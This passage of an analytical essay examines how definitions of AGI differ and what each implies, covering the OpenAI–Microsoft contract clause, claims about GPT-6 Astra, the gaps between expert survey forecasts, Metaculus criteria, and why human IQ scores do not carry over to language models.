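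Definitions also differ on whether workarounds count. Current systems make up for missing memory by taking in enormous amounts of text at once, and they reduce invented facts by searching outside sources. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Greg Brockman takes almost the opposite view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and he considers it a detail whether it does so through its weights or by writing notes in a scratchpad. Morris and colleagues also want definitions to concern capabilities rather than the processes behind them.

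Brockman's position seems right if the notes work as memory. We would not say a doctor has no memory of her patients because she keeps files on them. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs take a lot of compute and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A tester can check this. If a system with a notes file can recall last weekend's film and apply last month's corrections without prompting, it is hard to see why it should get zero for memory storage.

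### Definitions in contracts

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Companies that want to make payments or rights depend on AGI need a test that lawyers can apply, and profits are easier to audit than intelligence. This test has a profit threshold but no human comparison group or set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can make billions too. It could also exclude a highly capable system if its owner gave it away.

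In October 2025 the two companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Until AGI arrived, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service Azure had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to programmers. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to make its decision.

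Willison (2026), a history of the clause, quotes a joint statement from February 2026 saying that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Both stopped mattering in April, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, citing flexibility and certainty. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI makes capped payments to Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, takes that phrase to mean that the payments no longer depend on AGI, and The Decoder also reports the end of the clause.

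OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later. Under the October terms, if OpenAI's president had talked about AGI, people might have argued over whether the company had made a declaration. By September he could talk freely about AGI without putting Microsoft's exclusive rights in doubt.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

At the launch, Brockman said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman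 then shared Huang's post and welcomed the AGI era, but let people choose whether it began with Astra, with the model before it, or with the model after it.

It was Huang's second such announcement in six months. In March he had said that AGI had already been achieved, based on a test about whether AI could build a billion-dollar company. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had called the term effectively meaningless not long before the September post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors were indifferent to the claim.

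AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. There is no generally accepted one. On the published evidence, the verdicts come out roughly like this:

| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
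|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | a wide range of topics and tasks | meets it, as GPT-4 did |
| Turing's imitation game | conversation that people can't tell from a human's | probably meets it, on evidence from earlier GPT models |
| OpenAI's charter | better than humans at most economically valuable work | not shown |
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | no standard set of tasks |
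| Hendrycks and colleagues | full marks in ten domains | probably fails |
| ARC Prize | learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | shown only for one kind of game |
| Marcus and Brundage | at least eight of ten set tasks | fails, by Marcus's count |
| Reported contract test | $100 billion in profit | too new to judge |

The most relevant results for the charter are scores on office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can carry out a business process of many steps. Without scores from office workers on the same tasks, these results don't show that Astra is worse than people, even though both are well below 100 percent. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That is higher than the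 65.7 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which took nearly twice as long per task, but this result also lacks a human score for comparison.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded the day after the launch that Astra was "proto-AGI", partly because the evidence did not show that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. That is a fair reading, as long as the lack of evidence isn't taken as proof that Astra fails this test.

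Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not Astra, which came out almost a year after their paper. Astra would probably miss full marks because it still invents facts. Avoiding this is worth four points under memory retrieval, and GPT-5 earned none. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of invented facts, was 51 percent at the highest effort setting, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but hardly matches a careful adult. Astra's memory storage score could differ by up to ten points depending on whether the tester accepts a notes file.

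ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, so it met the efficiency requirement on those games. Whether it can learn any skill a human can is still unknown, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of life. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether systems can improve themselves. This is consistent with its statement, when it released ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

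Before Astra existed, the AI researcher Gary Marcus drew up a list of ten varied tasks with Miles Brundage, and they agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. After Huang's post, Marcus said that Astra met only one or two, and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Some of his tests would exclude Astra for reasons that have little to do with thought. His earlier list of five, which Morris and colleagues discuss, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system without a body can't attempt.

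*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reaches the conclusion in its title. It accuses Marcus of changing the subject because he answered Huang with the ten tasks instead of the Hendrycks definition, which he co-wrote. In Forrester's view, several of those tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. The complaint has some merit. Astra would probably fail by both standards, but "one or two out of ten" suggests a much weaker machine than a profile across ten domains would.

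### Which disagreements a test could settle

Some disputes about Astra are factual. Live Science reported that OpenAI's published hallucination rate for Astra changed from 4.2 percent to 2.0 percent and back after the launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy blamed such shifts on "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes until the score improves. Independent testers can check this by fixing the settings in advance and publishing every run. The gap between OpenAI's 4.2 percent and Artificial Analysis's 51 percent probably reflects different questions and counting methods, which both organizations could publish.

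Astra's overall standing is also partly a factual matter. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The most likely explanation is that the firm changed its index between the two results. Anyone can look up which tests each version included and how much each one counted. More runs of Astra won't show whether the new mixture is a better measure of general ability, because that depends on how the tests should be combined.

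The charter raises both kinds of dispute. Nobody has established how Astra compares with paid workers on most jobs. Even with results for every job, people could still disagree about whether "most" refers to hours or wages and whether plumbing counts. Similarly, Brockman and Hendrycks could watch the same model consult the same notes, agree on what it answered, and still disagree about whether it had a memory.

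Marcus has published his tasks and a pass mark, so a test could prove him wrong about Astra. No test could prove Huang's post wrong until he explains what he meant by AGI.

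## How forecasts change with the wording of the milestone

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The first group gave an even chance by 2047, and the second by 2116.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour requires that, whatever the occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than people and at lower cost. For both milestones, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage, such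 as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Read literally, the first milestone brings the second with it. Surgery is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. The chance of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. The forecasts have come out the other way round in all four surveys:

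| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so even the newest forecasts in the series predate the models released in those 21 months. About 10 percent of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team found people to invite.

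Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, but they list some ways in which the questions differed. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people had to make forecasts for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That last step seems the most likely explanation, because someone who has just pictured a job that is very hard to automate will probably take "all occupations" more literally than someone asked about "every task" without that preparation. AI Impacts could test this by dropping the preliminary questions for half the respondents. Some people may also think of a job as more than its tasks, since a nurse has to notice what needs doing next and answer for it if it goes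 wrong. Noticing is also a task, but a respondent in a hurry may not count it.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw 2023 answers too, so the averaging didn't create it. People asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. People asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for full automation. Forecasts for full automation were already very long in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance.

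The form of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays fixed. Half the respondents named years for given probabilities, and the other half named probabilities for given years. The median forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 20 years away in the first group and 40 in the second. Grace and colleagues, who fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging, also found that the time doubled, from 17 years to 34.

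Most people hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* called full automation "conceptually similar" to HLMI but left it out of the headline figure, and Adamczewski finds that the HLMI results have since had far more coverage. He would pool the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He also advises against quoting the middle date alone, because a single year hides how unsure and divided the respondents are. That advice is good whether or not the questions should be pooled. Pooling makes sense only if the two wordings roughly measure the same belief, and if respondents had two different events in mind, the 2073 date doesn't forecast either one.

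Even specialists misstate the wording. Survey respondents were instructed to ignore adoption when estimating the date of full automation, so a deployment requirement does not explain the later date. Yet Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, that the estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

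### One name, several milestones

The label HLMI is older than these surveys and originally referred to an easier milestone. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent expected an even chance of such a machine around 2040 to 2050. Experts in the latest AI Impacts survey gave about the same date, 2042, for a much harder milestone, so expert opinion moved more over the decade than the dates alone indicate. The later definition changed "most professions" to "every task" and "at least as well" to "better", and it also required the machine to be cheaper than human workers.

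The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast for reaching this milestone of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests.

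Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Someone who held both median views would therefore give AGI by 2050 a 40 percent chance, which is half of 80 percent. Her forecast would reach an even chance only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8), some years after 2050. A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the condition and so gives too early a date.

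Looser definitions produce much earlier forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. That is 16 years before the LEAP date, although both definitions leave out manual work. The last tenth of the jobs and the 90th-percentile standard probably account for part of the difference, and the rest may be disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including some for which it had no training. Twenty-three of them (22.3 percent) said such a system already exists. The poll is small, but its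 wording, "a wide range", sets a much lower bar than "every".

Polls can differ in both their wording and their respondents, so a fairer test asks the same people about different milestones. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did this with Anthropic staff and American adults. By 2030, 91 percent of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, but only a little over half expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work. Among American adults, 39 percent expect the discovery, while 5 percent of American workers expect AI to be able to do that much of their job. People evidently expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, so that a system could make an outstanding discovery and still have too many weak spots to do most of a job.

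People still disagree widely when the wording doesn't change. In the same survey, the staff's and the public's answers to one question about Nobel-level discoveries were 52 points apart. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement over dates, and note that people in the same organisation often reach very different views from the same data.

### Two questions on Metaculus

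Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids words like "every" by listing tests. It has one question on the first "weakly general AI" and another on the first "general AI system". In each case a single system has to pass all the tests:

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
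| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 percent on a hard set of pronoun puzzles (Winograd schemas) | at least 75 percent on every subject and 90 percent on average in a broad academic quiz |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam | 90 percent on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Action | exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model car with a robot body |

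In late July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

The SAT mathematics percentile sounds like the human-level part of the Metaculus question, but it no longer matters to the August 2028 forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on that section. The criterion also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of web text, which surely contains more than ten, so on a strict reading these models can't meet the criterion however well they score. The Turing test criterion is hard to judge because nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, and someone would have to decide what "would win" means. The date is likely to depend on one of these two clauses or on the limit on game practice.

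In the second question, the model car is probably the last test a system will pass, since it requires hands and the other three require only a computer. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on criteria like these have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. A forecaster who follows only language models could still be badly wrong about the date for this question, because it depends mainly on progress in robotics.

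### From thresholds to years

Suppose two people measure progress on one agreed scale and differ only about where the line belongs. Let T₁ be the lower threshold, T₂ the higher one, and r the rate of progress in points per year. The two dates then differ by

(T₂ − T₁) / r years.

If one definition requires 70 points and another requires 90, AI will meet them 20 years apart if it improves by one point a year, and two years apart if it improves by ten. The choice of definition determines whether the milestone matters to people now in mid-career if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, the two-year difference is smaller than most forecasters' uncertainty about either date.

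This formula gives the wait between two combining rules in the four-skill example. Another version applies to abilities that grow by doubling, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. If one definition requires tasks that take a skilled person a day and another requires tasks that take 256 working days, roughly a year, the thresholds are eight doublings apart. The second milestone then comes eight years after the first if the time horizon doubles every year, or two years and eight months after it if the time horizon doubles every four months.

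In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents put HLMI about 38 years away and full automation 142 years away. By the 2024 survey the waits were 18 and 74 years, so both had roughly halved, and the gap between them had shrunk from 104 years to 56. This is roughly what would happen if respondents still thought each milestone required the same amount of progress but expected that progress to come about twice as fast. Other explanations are possible, since AI Impacts invited authors from more venues after 2022, and some of the progress needed for each milestone had been made between the surveys. The gap may keep shrinking even if no one works out why the two questions get such different answers.

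The formula assumes a single rate of progress, r, between the lower threshold and the higher one. When the stricter definition adds a new skill, as the model car does, r has to be the rate of progress in that skill. If that progress stops, the system never meets the stricter definition, however fast everything else improves. Even when progress is fast, the choice of definition matters if a deadline falls between the two dates. For example, if a contract expires in a year and the dates are two years apart, the definition can determine who gets paid.

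### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027. If the wording leaves the definition open, her score depends on the one the judge chooses. She scores 0.09 if the judge decides that human-level AI has arrived, but 0.49 if the judge applies a stricter definition and decides that it hasn't.

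A forecast's milestone needs to specify the five parts of the comparison (system, humans, tasks, combining rule and conditions) and whether the machine must only be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. Astral Codex Ten's forecast handles this last distinction well by making two separate predictions. It gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. It then gives an even chance that the delay between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them will be less than ten years. The forecast doesn't specify how to tell when a system is "intelligent enough" for a job it hasn't been given, or whether 90 percent of jobs means occupations or workers.

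Scenarios that bundle several achievements are even harder to score. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If AI achieves the software and research goals but doesn't write novels worthy of a Pulitzer, a judge needs a rule for combining the results to decide whether progress was rapid. One commenter on the announcement argued that the 23 percent figure does not accurately reflect the panel's answers.

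A forecaster should also name the judge and the evidence the judge may use. Metaculus's tests are specific but tied to a contest that has closed. The LEAP question lets a majority of panelists decide, and they can consider things nobody foresaw. A LEAP forecast is therefore partly a prediction of how experts will use the term "AGI" decades from now. For a date a few years away, specific tests are probably better, as long as their writers check that a system built in the ordinary way can pass.

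## IQ and other human test scores as thresholds for machines

IQ tests seem to be a ready source of specific tests, because psychologists have spent more than a century giving them to people and working out how to score them. In 2019 the computer scientist Dimiter Dobrev proposed defining AI as any program whose IQ exceeds a chosen value. Dobrev designed his own test, but journalists usually report results on tests made for people. In July 2026, for example, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported an IQ of 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, higher than that of 99 percent of people.

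### How a raw score becomes an IQ

An IQ test has two parts, as MIT Technology Review (2015) explains: a set of questions, and a database of results from people who have already answered them. The tester counts the points a person earns, which gives a raw score. She then finds the person's rank among people of the same age in the database, called the norm sample. Finally she converts that rank to a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. If a fraction p of the norm sample scores lower, then

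IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a fraction p below it. The rest is arithmetic:

| IQ | z | People who score lower | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84.1% | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.87% | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 99.997% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | nearly everyone | 1 in 76 billion |

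About eight billion people are alive, so even if all of them took a perfect test, the best would score only about 195. But the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a test that psychologists give in person, has a norm sample of just 2,200 Americans, about 200 of them aged 25 to 29. Among 200 people, four or five should score 130 or above, and probably nobody would reach 145. The publisher had to smooth and extend the curve to assign higher scores, and the scale stops at 160.

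"An AI with an IQ of 200" has no defined meaning, because IQ scores are based on rank among people. If a "sprint quotient" converted each adult's rank over 100 metres into a score in the same way, the fastest person alive would score about 195. A motorbike would rank first whether it travelled at 50 kilometres an hour or 300, so its score could only be given as "higher than everyone's". Someone could extend the IQ scale by adding 15 points for every five extra right answers, but the result would then depend on how many questions the test contained and how hard they were.

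Early testers calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old scored 200. That formula fails for adults, since a typical 60-year-old doesn't perform twice as well as a typical 30-year-old.

Equal gaps in IQ are also not equal gaps in ability. Suppose that on some test a person needs 20 right answers to reach the middle of the norm sample, 26 to beat 84.1 percent of it and 29 to beat 97.7 percent. Going from an IQ of 100 to 115 then takes six more right answers, and going from 115 to 130 takes three. Whether those three show as much extra ability as the six depends on the questions, and the IQ scale doesn't record that. The 15-point steps are equal only because testers fitted the ranks to a bell curve.

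Age is another problem, because a machine has no meaningful age for choosing a comparison group. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) reports how ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, did on the verbal part of a test for young children. The same answers earned an average score when compared with those of four-year-olds and a below-average score when compared with those of children aged five to seven.

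### Why one score predicts others in people

People care about IQ because it predicts things the test doesn't directly measure. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, g, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the later evidence. A single weighted sum of scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation between people on a set of tests. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

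In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where λᵢ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on the general factor, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If a puzzle test has a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test 0.7, they correlate at 0.56. Someone who scores 130 on the puzzles has an expected vocabulary score of 100 + 0.56 × 30, or about 117. So even among people, a score on one test is only a rough guide to another. This is one reason not to turn exam percentiles straight into IQs, a mistake that Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* points out on a popular website for converting SAT scores. GPT-4's bar exam percentile would make an equally poor IQ.

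Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Some think g is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Others think tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, or that abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. On any of these accounts, the correlations are a fact about people, who grow up with similar brains. The equation doesn't guarantee them for a system built differently.

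Psychologists can compare scores across two populations only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same trait in the same way in both. Two test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever population they come from. For raw scores, the equation above gains a constant, τᵢ, the expected score at a fixed reference level of the trait. Invariance requires both τᵢ and λᵢ to match across the populations. If the constants differ, one population gets extra points that have nothing to do with the trait. If the loadings differ, a ten-point difference in scores represents a larger difference in the trait for one population than for the other.

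Digit span, a part of the WAIS-IV in which a person repeats a string of digits, shows how invariance can fail. Only 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29 can repeat nine digits, because they have to hold them in mind. A language model only has to copy the digits, which stay in its input as text while it answers. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave the test to ten models, and all ten repeated nine digits. But one of them, Google's Gemini Nano, a small model built to run on devices, repeated only three digits in reverse order, which 98 percent of young adults can do. About 1 percent of the norm sample had a gap that large between their forward and reverse scores. A psychologist would expect a young adult who repeated nine digits to have a good working memory, but the same inference would be badly wrong for Nano.

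### A small program with an average IQ

Programmers showed long before language models existed that IQ tests could mislead people about machines. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a program of about 960 lines that used keywords to identify the type of question and then applied a matching rule. For number sequences, it checked for a fixed difference between terms, a fixed ratio, or another familiar pattern. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Its average IQ across 12 tests was 96.27.

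That average is generous, because Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read. It couldn't handle pictures, directions or "odd one out" questions, and when it couldn't read a question with n options, they gave it 1/n of a point, the expected score from guessing. The spread of its scores is more revealing. It averaged about 105 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but about 68 on three tests from other sources. Sanghi and Dowe remarked that it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another, and their program's scores showed a smaller gap of this kind. An employer could safely infer that a person with an IQ of 96 can follow a conversation, but the program couldn't follow one.

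In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a third-year student's project, a quarter of a semester's work, had already passed some. Detterman had anticipated part of this objection by proposing two levels, where only a machine that passed tests its programmers hadn't seen would count as truly intelligent. That requirement addresses the worry in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can look at the tasks, work out the general solution themselves and write it into the program. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that the student's program also passed tests it hadn't seen, because IQ tests reuse a few types of question.

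Their deeper objection is that machines have no norm sample. A programmer can make a machine that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones, so the "average machine" means nothing, and psychologists can't calculate difficulty or loadings for machines as they do for people. Human loadings don't apply to machines either. Machines were good both at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading in people, and at completing series, which has a high one. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low loading, yet machines found it so hard that websites used it to keep out bots. A test made only of questions that machines fail would distinguish machines from people for a year or two, but it wouldn't measure intelligence in either.

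### Language models on IQ tests

Most of the AI IQs in news reports come from the website TrackingAI. It uses a test of 35 visual puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, and anyone can find the test online. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), TrackingAI describes the puzzles in words for models that can't see images. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer. The top score on this test rose from 135 in 2025 to 145 in April 2026.

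The questions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data. TrackingAI's Maxim Lott therefore created a second set and kept it offline. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. The older GPT-4o scored 95 and 64. Memorised answers may explain part of these gaps, but the unpublished questions may also be harder. Lott could check whether they are by giving both sets to the same people. GPT-5.6 passed 130 even on the unpublished test, scoring 136 in July 2026.

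The form of the questions can matter more than whether they are secret. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* gives TrackingAI's results for April 2026 on the public test, where several models took it both ways:

| Model | Puzzles described in words | Puzzles shown as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
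| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first with images and came last with words, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that a model scored 73 on the public test and 130 on the unpublished one. It calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro, but judging by the 73, it seems to have been GPT-5.4 Pro. A model that can reach 130 on unseen puzzles probably can reason well enough for the public ones, so the 73 is probably due to a problem with the format or the replies.

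Small differences between models' scores mean little, because one question is worth several IQ points. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles, which put it above about nine people in ten, or at an IQ of about 119. The models that later scored 145 can have solved at most ten more, so if the scoring stayed the same, each extra puzzle was worth at least 2.6 points on average. Each question seems to be worth more on the unpublished test, where ETtoday reports July 2026 scores of about 117, 123, 130 and 136. The gaps of six or seven points probably represent one question each. In that case, GPT-5.6 answered only one more question correctly than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 130.

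Clinical tests give a fuller picture than puzzles. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT parts of an earlier Wechsler test, on which it got the highest possible marks for general knowledge and for explaining how two things are alike. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, and GPQA*, a commentator's page, gives the resulting verbal IQ as 155. The 2024 study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested memory and vision, using the norms for people aged 25 to 29:

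| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

These models have no overall IQ score because it would also require testing processing speed, and the researchers found no fair way to do that. GPT-4o's three scores average 116, but none of them is close to that number. A 92-point gap between memory and perception, like GPT-4o's, occurs in about one in a thousand people in the norm sample. A clinician who saw this gap in a patient would suspect an injury or a disorder, but the models from all three companies showed a similar one.

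### A general factor among models

Researchers now have enough language models to treat them as a population of test-takers. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the average correlation between those benchmarks was 0.73. A general factor had an average loading of 0.81, so it explained about 66 percent of the variation (0.81 squared). Later studies used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of those benchmarks, the main component explained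 90 percent of the variation.

All these shares are above the 40 to 60 percent typical of people, probably because models differ more widely in overall quality than people do, not because they have more general intelligence. If a school gave the same tests to pupils of all ages from five to 18, a huge general factor would appear, because older pupils would do better at everything. Models likewise range from small to enormous and from old to new. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90 to 77 percent. So release date explains some of the factor, and differences in size, training data and budget may explain much of the rest. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

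Krakauer's title refers to a second finding, that the factor weakened as companies began to train models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 percent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The fall may be real, but this evidence hardly supports it. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change, and random scores for four models on four tests would produce a main component of about 60 percent by chance. With all the models pooled, the share on these benchmarks stayed above 90 percent throughout.

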